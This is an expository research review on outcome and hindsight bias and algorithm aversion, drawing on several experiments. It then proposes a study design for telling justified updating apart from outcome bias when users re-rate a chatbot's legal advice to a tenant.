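In their first experiment, 20 students judged 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

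Across seven such pairs, the average gap was 0.70 points. Although students saw both endings, they scored the successful version higher in 44.3% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9.3%, and both the same in the rest. If they had only been inconsistent, they would have favoured each ending about equally often.

Baron and Hershey then ran three similar experiments, with wider scales and other kinds of decision.

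| Experiment | What students judged | Students | Average gap | Gap as share of scale | Better ending scored higher | Worse ending scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medical decisions | 20 | 0.70 of 6 points | 12% | 44.3% | 9.3% |
| 2 | Medical decisions | 41 | 3.5 to 5.0 of 60 points | 6–8% | 49.1% | 16.0% |
| 3 | Gambles, by what the person won | 40 | 9.9 of 60 points | 17% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
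| 3 | Safe choices, by what the gamble would have paid | 40 | 5.0 of 60 points | 8% | 46.5% | 13.2% |
| 4 | Medical decisions | 29 | 2.9 of 60 points | 5% | 31.0% | 12.6% |
| 4 | The physician's future competence | 25 | 3.4 of 100 points | 3% | 26.7% | 11.3% |

The largest gap came from the gambles, where there was least room for hidden information. In one, a man chooses between a guaranteed $200 and an 80% chance of $300. Students knew that a fair roulette wheel decided the result, yet they rated the gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

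They also judged him by the outcome of the gamble he had turned down. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. Similarly, a tenant who follows advice not to sue could rate that advice lower if she later hears that a neighbour won a similar case.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored it, but all four had scored decisions that turned out well higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

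In the fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked all the students whether outcomes should count, and analysed only the ratings of those who said they should not. One person who thought they should count wrote, "I don't respect doctors who are responsible for people's death". Baron and Hershey also explained that hospital staff, not the physician, carried out the operation, so students couldn't treat a death as a sign of clumsy surgery. The gap was smaller but still there, and it also appeared when students predicted the physician's future competence, which is the closest of these measures to a user's trust in an assistant.

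Seeing both endings might have suggested to students that the ending mattered, so in the last experiment each of 111 students saw only one. They imagined a classmate choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. The classmate drew once from each deck and either won both times or lost both times. Before and after the draws, students said whether they would let the classmate make two more choices for them.

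Of the 56 students whose classmate won, 18 became more willing and 1 became less willing. Of the 55 whose classmate lost, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 students across both groups didn't change their answers.

Some students rewarded the worse decision. One classmate drew a black card from the mystery deck, which suggested that it held few red cards, so switching to the ordinary deck made sense. Another drew a red card from the mystery deck, which was a reason to stay with it, but switched anyway and got lucky. Of 29 students, 13 became more willing to rely on the lucky classmate, compared with 3 of 29 for the one who made the better decision but was unlucky.

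Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad outcome draws attention to the arguments against a decision. They asked students how important each argument was. When a physician had decided to operate, students gave more weight to the reasons for operating if the operation succeeded. They didn't do this when the patient had made the decision, but they still rated the decision higher after a success, so attention explains only part of the bias.

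### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure an effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* reports a larger replication that used only the bypass story. Aiyer and colleagues preregistered it, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Each of 692 people read one of four versions of the story, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

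| Who decided | Average score after success | Average score after failure | Gap | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a person who read that the physician's decision ended well has about a 78% chance of scoring it higher than a person who read that it ended badly. For the patient's decision, the chance is about 71%.

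In the original experiment, the gaps for this story were only 0.90 for the physician and 0.25 for the patient, probably in part because many of Baron and Hershey's students repeated their first answer. Aiyer and colleagues also required participants to state correctly whether the operation had succeeded before scoring the decision, which may have made the outcome more prominent. Some people may have suspected that the physician knew more about the patient than was in the story. If so, part of the larger gap for physicians would be reasonable.

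Average scores stayed above zero when the operation failed, so people didn't condemn the decision overall, but they disagreed about it much more. The standard deviation for the physician's decision was 0.84 after a success and 1.55 after a failure, so some people must have marked it down heavily and others hardly at all.

Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most people in this larger group thought they should take the outcome into account. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), their average answer was 4.44 after a success and 4.20 after a failure. They answered after scoring the decision, so they may have been defending their scores. Some may also have understood "the outcome" to include the 8% risk of death. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and their ratings of the decision still differed by 0.75 points between success and failure (d = 0.64).

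Neither experiment had a group that scored the decision without learning the outcome. So we can't tell how much of the gap between scores after good and bad outcomes comes from people rewarding success and how much from people punishing failure. A user first rates an answer before any outcome is known, so if she re-rates it after bad luck, her rating would probably change by only part of that gap.

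The bias has not appeared in every replication. In a 2010 experiment, people judged how ethical a decision was partly by its chance outcome, but the main test in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm that result.

### Errors that look obvious afterwards

Baron and Hershey told people the odds because hindsight bias could otherwise have changed what people thought the odds were. *Hindsight bias* describes a 1975 experiment on that bias, in which students read about the events leading up to an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Researchers told four groups different endings, each presented as true: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. A fifth group served as a comparison. Everyone then said how likely they would have thought each ending beforehand.

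Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, reports that people who were told an outcome thought it had been more likely, whether or not it was the true one. They also changed their views about which facts in the account had been relevant. In a further experiment, people overestimated what they would have known without being told the outcome. They were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

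FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, with 890 people, and two failed attempts. Many studies have found hindsight bias in other settings, so the failures are probably better evidence about his particular experiments than about the bias in general.

Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both lower the same score. Suppose an experienced lawyer had confirmed that the tenant had a 70% chance of winning in small claims court. The tenant would rate the advice to sue 6 if her chance of winning was 70% and 4 if it was 50%. After losing, she feels that her chance was only ever 50% and rates the advice 2. Hindsight bias accounts for the drop from 6 to 4, and outcome bias for the drop from 4 to 2.

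The same thing can happen with a factual error. Once the tenant knows that the legal limit is 21 days, 60 may seem absurdly long, and she may decide that the assistant was careless or that she had doubted it all along. She is right to lower her score for accuracy, but she might also call the error careless because it now seems obvious, even if few people could have spotted it. Before the reveal, people in Warren and colleagues' experiment thought wrong answers were almost as accurate as right ones, so anyone who later claimed that the mistake had been obvious was probably misremembering.

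In 1988, Baron and Hershey thought hindsight bias probably also distorts judgments of quality, though nobody had yet shown it. Aiyer and colleagues found a hint of this. People who read that the operation had failed thought others were slightly less likely to have chosen it (an average of 3.78 out of 5, compared with 4.04 after a success). In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the outcome bias. The rest must have had other causes, unless the question was a poor measure of how obvious the failure seemed.

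### When the judge can see the effort

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding outcome bias*, studied people whose judgments had consequences, unlike those of students rating a fictional physician. In their experiment, one person (the principal) depended on the effort of another (the agent) and could punish the agent. Luck also affected the result. The principals could see exactly how much effort the agents had made, but luck still biased their judgments.

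This kind of punishment gives agents less reason to work hard, because they can still suffer for bad luck. Brownback and Kuhn tried letting principals choose whether to learn about the luck, but the principals didn't avoid the information that biased them. Handing the judgment to independent third parties didn't help either. When agents controlled the information instead, they used the principals' bias to reduce their own punishment.

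In one investment experiment, though, advice eliminated the outcome bias in people's judgments of decision quality, especially after bad outcomes. In *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* (Bachmann, 2018), some people made investment decisions with an adviser, whose role was to remove doubt about which decision was best, and others decided without one. Bachmann then randomly assigned them to a gain, a loss or neither, and they judged the quality of the decision.

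However, advised people reacted more emotionally to bad outcomes than unadvised people who thought equally well of their decision. They were also less willing to make the same decision again after a loss. A client can therefore accept that the advice was good and still be upset enough to abandon it. In a re-rating study, she might give an answer the same quality score as before but a lower satisfaction score.

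It is hard to say why seeing the agent's effort didn't help in one experiment while advice did in the other. Knowing how hard someone tried doesn't show that they chose the best option. The principals were also judging someone else, while the investors were judging their own decisions. Bachmann's result depends on the adviser being right. An assistant that convinces the tenant its advice was the best available could protect bad advice from fair criticism just as well.

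### Identical records from AI, people and dice

People who use an assistant over time judge it on a series of answers. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested whether people draw the same conclusions from a record of successes and failures regardless of whether an AI, a person or dice produced it. They recruited 900 people online and analysed data from 810 after dropping the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%.

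Each person saw 24 records of eight results each and decided for each record whether to count on the next result being a success. Three groups saw the same records but read different descriptions of where they came from. One group read that they came from language models predicting stock prices, another that they came from human forecasters, and the third that they came from dice rolls that succeeded or failed against a hidden threshold.

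People were 61 percentage points more likely to rely on a human forecaster after a record of mostly successes than after the reverse record of mostly failures. The difference was 56 points for an AI and 30 points for dice.

Herold and colleagues conclude that people react most strongly to a person's record, less strongly to an AI's, and least strongly to that of dice. The gap between AI and dice is clear. The 5-point gap between AI and people is less certain, because it was significant in a regression but not in a simpler test that compared one average reaction per participant. The regression allowed for some participants being more optimistic than others, but not for some reacting more strongly, which can make a small difference look more certain than it is.

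It was reasonable to consider the record in all three cases, even with the dice. The threshold stayed the same throughout each record, so six successes in eight rolls probably meant that the threshold was easy to meet. Someone who thought all six possible thresholds were equally likely should have put the chance of another success at about 70%. People seem to have relied too little on the dice's record, perhaps because they thought of dice as pure chance.

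People were also about 14 points less likely to count on another success from the dice when the successes came late in the record instead of early. This fits the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random process is "due" for a reversal. The order made almost no difference on average in the records of the AI and the human forecasters.

These decisions measure what people expected next, not how they rated an answer they had already received. Nobody saw the reasoning behind any prediction. The experiment therefore can't show whether people rate a sound AI answer lower when bad luck makes it wrong, but it suggests that they treat an AI's successes and failures as signs of skill, much as they do a person's.

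### Giving up on an algorithm after a mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people preferred human forecasters to more accurate algorithms, particularly after seeing the algorithms make mistakes. Herold and colleagues credit them with introducing the idea of algorithm aversion.

This differs from outcome bias in the strict sense, because a mistake is real evidence about an algorithm. People's error is to react so strongly that they switch to something worse. If an algorithm's forecasts of a river's height are off by 10 cm on average and a person's are off by 15 cm, the algorithm is still the better choice the day after it is off by 40 cm, provided it hasn't changed.

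In the second stage of Herold and colleagues' experiment, people learned how many of their 24 guesses had been right, then chose an AI or a human forecaster for one more round. The researchers had arranged the task so that the most popular guesses were mostly right for half the groups and mostly wrong for the others. The table shows how many people chose the AI.

| Records seen in the first stage | Popular guesses mostly wrong | Popular guesses mostly right |
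|---|---|---|
| Dice | 84% | 79% |
| Human forecasters | 88% | 75% |
| AI | 47% | 65% |

The effect of feedback on people's willingness to stay with the same source did not differ significantly between the AI and human groups. But the feedback was about people's own guesses, and only indirectly about the forecaster.

The more striking difference is that about four-fifths of people who had seen only dice wanted the AI, compared with little more than half of those who had seen the AI succeed and fail. Across all the records people saw, the AI was right exactly half the time, because each record had a mirror image. The difference looks like algorithm aversion, though people may have wanted a change from what they had seen. If that were the main reason, people who had seen human forecasters would probably have chosen the AI more often than the dice group did, but they didn't.

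In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023) looked at what happens straight after bad advice and over the following rounds. They asked 100 people in Britain to manage flood defences and kept the data of the 87 who passed their checks. In each of ten rounds, people forecast a river's water level, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own and learned the true level. Half the advice was labelled "algorithm" and half "expert", but the numbers were identical. The adviser's first forecast was badly wrong, and following it cost people 30% of their starting money, but the other nine forecasts were good.

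The researchers measured how far people moved their forecasts towards the advice. Someone who first forecast 200 cm, saw advice of 300 cm and settled on 240 cm had moved 40% of the way, which is a weight of 0.4. The average weight was 0.40 for the algorithm's advice and 0.31 for the expert's.

After the bad forecast, people didn't lose more trust in the algorithm than in the expert, as measured by the weight they gave the advice. The change in weight from the first round to the second differed by only 0.007 between the two. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its standard error implies that the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.26 to +0.28, a wide range given that the average weight was 0.36. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

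By the tenth round, the weight people gave the algorithm had risen by about 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert. This difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold unless the analysis also accounts for people's initial expectations. It suggests that people can regain confidence in an algorithm after a mistake if they keep seeing good forecasts.

People in this experiment could also see the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which gave them a reason to treat the first miss as unusual. Users of a chatbot rarely have such a record, so they may react more strongly to a single error.

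### How large might the bias be for chatbot answers?

None of the forecasting experiments or chatbot studies described earlier gave people the same chatbot answer and varied only their luck. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people who got bad news learned that the answer was false, and in Liang and colleagues' mock shop, bad purchases mostly came from false answers.

The results for the bypass story can be roughly compared with those from the mock shop. In the replication, the average score was 1.1 points lower after a failure than after a success, or about 18% of the width of the scale. The same share of the shop's 5-point satisfaction scale would be about 0.7 points. Customers who bought an unsuitable product seem to have lowered their ratings by a little over 2 points, so outcome bias of the size found in the replication would explain about a third of that drop.

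That comparison is crude because one group judged a stranger's decision about surgery, while the other rated their satisfaction with their own purchase. It is also reasonable for customers to be less satisfied with the wrong television. Still, an average shift of 2 points after a false answer is hard to explain by outcome bias alone. A shift of half a point after a sound answer and bad luck is about what we would expect from these experiments.

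## How can a study tell justified updating from outcome bias?

A study can separate justified updating from outcome bias only if the quality of the advice and the user's luck vary independently. The tenant's dispute over the $900 cleaning charge suits such a study because a tenant can lose in court after good advice and win after bad advice.

### Separating good advice from good luck

Suppose researchers invent 12 disputes between tenants and landlords and ask people to play the tenants. Each person reads a question and a chatbot's answer, which says that the tenant's evidence gives her a good chance and that she should sue. The wording is the same in every version, so the answer can't sound more convincing in one than in another. The evidence the tenant gave the chatbot varies, but participants don't see it at first. In half the versions, it includes dated photographs of a clean apartment,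 and experienced lawyers put her chance of winning at 70%, so the answer is sound. In the other half, the photographs are blurred and undated, and the lawyers put her chance at 40%, so the answer is unsound. The researchers then choose at random whether she wins or loses.

Crossing the two factors gives four versions of each dispute. The table shows how the answer's quality score should have changed by the time people know both how strong the evidence was and who won.

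| | She wins | She loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | Ends no lower than it began | Ends no lower than it began |
| Unsound answer | Falls | Falls by the same amount |

Any difference between the two columns is outcome bias. Liang and colleagues' mock shop had few cases where sound advice ended badly or unsound advice ended well.

A study should show each participant only one ending to any given dispute. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, illustrate why with two careful drivers, Frank and Su. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su gets to work without incident. People who read about only one of the drivers tend to blame Frank more than Su, but most people who read about both blame them equally. Kneer and Skoczeń take this kind of difference as evidence of bias, because the effect of the ending shrinks when people can consider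 whether it should matter.

Experiments on medical decisions fit this pattern. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, where each person judged one ending, reports a gap of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was 0.21 to 0.53 in Baron and Hershey's original experiment, where students judged both endings. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because researchers calculate the standard deviation differently for paired scores. But a user normally sees only her own result, so a study that showed people both endings would probably underestimate the bias in everyday ratings.

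Each person can still rate several different disputes, such as one from each version. Baron and Hershey kept matching cases as far apart as possible and gave half their students the cases in reverse order. Researchers can also repeat the analysis using only the first dispute each person rated, before anyone could notice that the endings varied.

### Control groups

A second score can differ from the first for reasons unrelated to the reveal. To measure their effect, the researchers randomly assign people to one of four groups.

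| Group | What people do |
|---|---|
| Full reveal | Rate the answer, learn how strong the evidence was, rate again, learn who won, rate again |
| Evidence only | Rate the answer, learn how strong the evidence was, rate again, read a neutral page, rate again |
| No reveal | Rate the answer three times, with a neutral page before each new rating |
| Final rating only | Read the answer, learn how strong the evidence was, learn who won, rate once |

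The no-reveal group shows how much scores drift without a reveal, for example because people lose interest. It also helps to measure regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a tenant thinks an answer deserves a 5 but gives it a 4, 5 or 6 depending on her mood. If she gives it a 6, her next score will probably be lower, even if she has learned nothing new about the answer.

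In an experiment that keeps all participants, those who start with ratings that are too high and those who start too low should roughly cancel out. But a study that follows up only answers that got a thumbs-up will tend to find a fall in ratings even if nobody changes their mind. A group chosen in the same way but not shown the outcome would have a similar fall, which the researchers could subtract from the fall in the group that saw it.

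The neutral page might explain how long a small claims hearing lasts. It gives everyone a similar amount to read and a similar wait between ratings. Otherwise, only the people who got the reveal would have a break and something new to think about.

People who rate only at the end have no earlier score to remember or defend. This matters because giving an earlier answer can affect later ones, as two almost identical experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń show. People read about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river. She took precautions against floods in previous years, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending the river stays low, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. One experiment asked people how likely a flood was only after they read the ending, while the other asked both before and after. Giving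 a probability first reduced the effect of the ending somewhat but didn't remove it.

If first scores have the same influence, a re-rating study will understate how much the reveal changes people's opinions. Suppose people in the full-reveal group give an average final score of 4.0, and people who rate only at the end give an average of 3.4. The earlier ratings probably kept the final score about 0.6 points higher.

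Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2023), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, studied people who made three judgments in sequence. They add two influences to earlier accounts of hindsight bias: how people's earlier answers become fixed over time, and what people think the task implies. Both could affect scores in a re-rating study.

In experiments that give people information, a familiar problem is that participants guess what the researchers want and answer accordingly. Economists call this an experimenter demand effect, and *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) covers it in its recommendations for such studies. One precaution is to tell participants that the study is about how clearly chatbots explain legal disputes, and to include questions about clarity. This cover story is true if the researchers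 also analyse the answers to those questions.

A more thorough precaution is to collect the last rating a few weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated survey, though the researchers would have to show the conversation again and some people would drop out. They can also measure the problem by telling some participants, "We expect people to lower their scores when the tenant loses." If this explicit hint lowers scores by only another 0.1 points, an unspoken one probably has little effect.

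### Revealing the evidence before the outcome

In the full-reveal group, people learn how well the evidence supported the answer before they learn who won. This order removes the main reason Baron and Hershey gave for taking outcomes into account, because the verdict can't be a clue to hidden information once participants have seen everything the chatbot was given.

Most people can't tell from photographs and a lease how likely a tenant is to win, so the page should also give an expert estimate: "Before the hearing, three lawyers reviewed this file and put the tenant's chance of winning at 70%." Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to reduce the effect of an outcome on people's judgments. Asking people for a probability beforehand and asking them to consider alternative outcomes both helped somewhat. Having an expert state what the probability had been before the event worked best.

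The lawyers' estimate makes it possible to identify outcome bias, but it probably also reduces that bias. A real tenant usually has no such estimate, so her bias may be larger than the study finds.

The researchers should also check that people accepted the estimate by asking them, after the disclosure and again after the verdict, "Before the hearing, what was the tenant's chance of winning?" If the average answer drops from 70% to 55% after she loses, people are showing hindsight bias. If someone still says 70% but gives a lower quality score, that is a clearer sign of outcome bias alone.

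People may also lower their scores because the outcome makes them think the chatbot was careless. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people blame someone more for an accident with a worse outcome mainly because they think the person was more negligent. Nobes et al. discuss whether hindsight bias or more rational updating best explains this. Showing raters the evidence before the outcome helps to distinguish the two here, because a lost case is then no longer a clue to a hidden mistake.

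Knowing the outcome can also make people give less weight to quality. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, one player, the agent, could buy another, the principal, up to four extra winning numbers on a six-sided die, at 50 cents each. The principal saw exactly how many numbers the agent had bought and could pay to reduce the agent's earnings. Principals' punishments were twice as responsive to how many numbers the agent had bought when they didn't yet know how the die had landed as when they did.

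The evidence-only group allows a similar comparison. Suppose its members score sound answers 3 points higher than unsound ones, while people who also know the verdicts score them only 2 points higher. In that case, learning the verdicts has made ratings less sensitive to whether an answer is sound.

### What to ask

At each stage, people answer four separate questions.

| What it measures | Question | Ends of the 7-point scale |
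|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied are you with the help you got from this answer? | Very dissatisfied – very satisfied |
| Perceived accuracy | How accurate is what the answer says about the evidence and the law? | Completely inaccurate – completely accurate |
| Quality given what could be known | Consider only the evidence the chatbot had when it answered. Was it right to advise the tenant to sue? | Clearly wrong – clearly right |
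| Trust in the system | How much would you rely on this chatbot's advice in a different dispute? | Not at all – completely |

The question about quality has to tell raters explicitly to ignore the verdict, because many people think results should count. Otherwise the researchers might call someone biased who had only answered a different question. The scale should also label points between its ends. On Baron and Hershey's scale, the midpoint meant that the decision and its opposite were equally good, and the next point up meant "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". A tenant can use a label like that to say the advice was reasonable without claiming it was certain to work.

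The wording should stay the same throughout, without a reminder of the verdict like the one in Warren and colleagues' second set of questions. Varying the order of the questions also helps. If people give lower quality scores right after answering the satisfaction question, their disappointment may be affecting their judgment of the advice.

Kneer and Skoczeń's farmer study shows why researchers can't substitute one question for another. Kneer and Skoczeń asked people how blameworthy the farmer was and how much punishment she deserved. People's beliefs about whether she had good reason to expect no flood and whether she should have known the risk accounted for most of the flood's effect on blame. Beliefs about risk and negligence accounted for only about a third of its effect on punishment. This analysis relies on correlations among people's answers, so it can't establish causation. But it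 suggests that researchers should expect satisfaction ratings to change after the verdict is revealed, even if quality scores do not.

A study should compare trust separately because people may think that luck reveals character. Brownback and Kuhn showed outsiders how many numbers an agent had bought in one round and whether the principal had won. The outsiders then guessed the average number the same agent bought over all 13 rounds, and earned $1 if they came within 0.1. The die roll gave no information about that average, yet bad luck lowered their guesses by as much as seeing the agent's effort fall by a quarter of a standard deviation. Similarly, a tenant who loses might rate the chatbot's advice fairly but still expect its next answer to be worse.

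Before revealing anything, the researchers should also ask, "What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the chatbot has judged the evidence correctly?" They need these probabilities to check that expected shifts average to zero.

Paying people based on their accuracy can encourage honest estimates. Suppose people start with $1 and lose the square of their error. Someone who says an answer is 80% likely to be sound loses 4 cents if it is and 64 cents if it isn't. A person who believes 80% expects to lose 16 cents by saying so and 20 cents by claiming 100%. Researchers can simply tell people that honest estimates earn the most on average, since explaining the formula could confuse them.

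Giving a probability before learning the outcome can reduce the outcome's effect, so the researchers should ask only a random half of the participants for one. They can then compare the two halves to see whether asking changed the later ratings.

### Splitting a fall of two points

Suppose that when the tenant loses, the average quality score for an unsound answer falls by 2.2 points from the first rating to the last. In the no-reveal group, it falls by 0.2. Call the first and last scores *F* and *L*. The net shift is

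(*L* − *F* with a reveal) − (*L* − *F* without a reveal) = −2.2 − (−0.2) = −2.0

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, removes drift, but the remaining fall of 2.0 includes both people's response to the weak evidence and their response to the lost case.

The sound answers help to separate justified updating from outcome bias. Suppose people first score a sound answer 5.0, raise the score to 5.6 when they learn that the evidence was strong, and lower it to 4.8 when they learn that the tenant lost. In the evidence-only group, the score stays at 5.6. Learning of the loss therefore lowers the score by 0.8 points, even though people already knew that the advice was sound. Comparing only the first and last scores would show a fall of 0.2 and miss most of the bias.

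If losing has the same effect on unsound answers, outcome bias accounts for 0.8 points of their net fall of 2.0, and justified updating accounts for the remaining 1.2.

A bad outcome may not affect ratings of sound and unsound answers equally. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, principals took away about $1.50 on average after bad luck and $0.50 after good luck. Luck affected the punishment at every level of effort, but more when the agent had bought fewer than three numbers. People may likewise lower their ratings of unsound answers more after a bad outcome. But the effect could instead be smaller for unsound answers, because a score already at 2 can fall only one more point.

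| Effect of losing on unsound answers | Outcome bias | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large as for sound answers | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| The same | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| One and a half times as large | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Two and a half times as large | 2.0 | 0 |

The cases the tenant wins provide a check. Suppose a win raises the score for a sound answer by a net 0.3 points, while the score for an unsound answer still falls by a net 0.9 points from its first rating when the tenant wins.

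| | Net shift after a win | Net shift after a loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer, from the rating after the disclosure | +0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 |
| Unsound answer, from the first rating | −0.9 | −2.0 | 1.1 |

The difference between winning and losing is the same for sound and unsound answers, which supports the estimate of 0.8. If unsound answers that won had fallen by only 0.3, the difference would be 1.7 for unsound answers and 1.1 for sound ones, and the assumption of equal effects would look wrong. If losing made up the same share of the difference in both cases, it would account for about 1.2 points of the fall, leaving 0.8 for updating.

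The middle rating gives a more direct answer. If ratings of unsound answers fall by a net 1.2 when people learn about the evidence and by another 0.8 when they learn the verdict, the researchers don't have to assume that the two effects of losing are equal. But people who have just rated an answer may be reluctant to change their rating again, which would make the second fall too small. In everyday life, users often learn both at once, as the buyers in the mock shop did, so it would be useful to show some participants the evidence and the verdict on the same page and compare the total fall in their ratings with the sum of the two steps.

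Even if the 1.2-point change is updating, meaning that people responded to relevant information, they may have responded too strongly or too weakly. The researchers could check this by asking lawyers who don't know the verdicts to score the same answers with the evidence in front of them. If the lawyers gave the unsound answers about the same score as participants did after the disclosure, the updating would look justified.

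### Analysing the ratings

The subtractions above treat every point on the scale as equal, but the step from 7 to 6 may mean more to people than the step from 4 to 3. An ordinal model uses only the order of the scores. For each possible score *k*, it estimates

log odds of a score above *k* = threshold for *k* + effects of the stage, evidence and verdict + person + dispute

The odds are the chance of a score at or above a given level divided by the chance of a lower score. The thresholds allow the steps between scores to differ in size. The "effects" should include combinations, such as the extra effect of losing when the evidence was weak.

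The choice of scale, such as odds or percentage points, can affect whether losing seems to have an equal effect on sound and unsound answers. Suppose 80% of people rate a sound answer above 4, odds of 4 to 1. If losing divides the odds by 4, they become even, and the share falls by 30 percentage points to 50%. If 20% rate an unsound answer above 4, the same division lowers the share by 14 points to about 6%. The effect is equal in odds, but in percentage points it is about half as large for the unsound answer. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data.

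The last two terms in the formula are random effects, which make this a mixed model. The term for the person accounts for some people being stricter than others. The model should also let people differ in how strongly they react to a loss, because an average fall of 0.8 could mean that everyone lowered their ratings by about that much or that a few people lowered theirs by much more.

The term for the dispute allows for differences between cases, which can be large. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the average gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 1.23 points for one choice between two medical tests, but −0.05 for ordering a worthless test. A study that used only the first decision would have reached a very different conclusion about outcome bias from one that used only the second. Warren and colleagues used one question for each topic, so they couldn't separate how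 people respond to medical answers in general from how they respond to an answer about labetalol. They analysed their 5-point scales with ANOVA, which compares averages. That is unlikely to matter for the very large fall in trust after a wrong answer, but it could matter for small effects, such as those of the confidence labels.

An ordinal model also can't recover information that the scale never recorded. If nearly everyone first rates a sound answer 7, their later ratings can't show that their opinion improved. Researchers should test the answers beforehand and choose ones whose initial ratings are nearer the middle, or use a scale from 0 to 100.

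Separating the fall in scores into updating and outcome bias also takes many people. The estimate of 1.2 points for updating depends on four average shifts, each of which adds some uncertainty: unsound answers with and without the reveals, and sound answers with and without the verdict. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people's changes in trust after a wrong answer had a standard deviation of 1.231 on a 5-point scale, or about 1.85 on a 7-point scale. If quality scores varied as much, 100 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 0.7 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9. Halving the margin would take 400 people in each group.

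### When only some people learn the outcome

In everyday use, researchers can't decide who learns the outcome. A tenant who ignores the advice to sue never finds out whether she would have won. People who follow advice probably rated it higher to begin with, so their ratings can fall further.

Suppose 100 tenants get the same advice, and half rate it 6 and half rate it 4. Of those who rated it 6, 30 sue, and of those who rated it 4, 10 sue. Everyone who sues later rates it 4, so 30 ratings fall by 2 points and 10 stay the same, an average shift of −1.5. If all 100 had sued and reacted in the same way, the average shift would have been −1.0.

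The researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to the tenants who sued despite being less likely to. Among tenants who scored the advice 6, 60% sued, so each one who sued counts as 1 / 0.6 people. Among those who scored it 4, 20% sued, so each one who sued counts as 1 / 0.2. Each group then counts as 50 people, and the average shift is −1.0. But this corrects only for differences that the researchers measured. If tenants with better photographs were also more likely to sue, the estimate would still be wrong unless the researchers had recorded the quality of the photographs.

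Researchers can sometimes tell every participant the outcome. Liang and colleagues could have told people who bought nothing whether the product they had considered met their requirement. If a tenant never sued, nobody can know how her case would have ended, but she could read how similar cases turned out.

A study can also encourage a random half of the tenants to sue, for example by offering to pay the court fee. Suppose 60% of the tenants who get the offer sue and 40% of the others do. Ratings shift by an average of −0.9 points across everyone in the first group and −0.6 across everyone in the second. The offer therefore led an extra 20% of tenants to sue and lowered the average rating by another 0.3 points. Dividing −0.3 by 0.2 gives an average effect of −1.5 points for the tenants who sued because of the offer. This estimate is valid only if the offer affects ratings just by getting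 people to sue, which would not be true if tenants who were grateful for the money rated everything more kindly.

The researchers should also ask everyone for the second rating on the same day. Gebreegziabher and colleagues' browser extension asked for it when a related email arrived, which leaves out people whose plans produced no result.

A study shouldn't let people choose whether to see the outcome, because those who look may differ from those who don't. An evidence-only group would also lose most of its members. In Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, nearly 90% of principals looked at the result of the die roll before deciding on a punishment when looking was free, and 30% were willing to pay to see it.

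### The ethics of giving people wrong advice

These studies have to show participants bad answers, which some might remember and act on. The wrong answers Warren and colleagues used included a dangerously high dose of a real blood-pressure drug. Their survey took about six and a half minutes on average, so most people saw the error corrected within minutes.

A no-reveal group would not see that correction during the study, so the researchers have to show it after the last rating and check with a question that people understood it. They also have to reach anyone who leaves early, for instance by message. Collecting the last rating weeks later would leave the wrong answer uncorrected until then, which would be hard to justify for a drug dose. An invented drug or the tenancy rules of a fictional city are safer topics, since nobody can act on the advice.

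The random verdicts raise a smaller problem. Researchers who present an invented dispute as real deceive people about how it ended, but they can avoid this by saying at the start that the cases are fictional. Using real disputes would be more lifelike, but the tenants who lost would probably have had weaker cases, so the verdict would no longer vary independently of the evidence.

Liang and colleagues used simulated outcomes partly because exposing people to real consequences is ethically difficult. Small payments are a compromise. Brownback and Kuhn's principals stood to win $6 on the die, so they had some reason to care about the result. Participants who play the tenant could get a $2 bonus if she wins, though they may still react more mildly than they would to losing $900.

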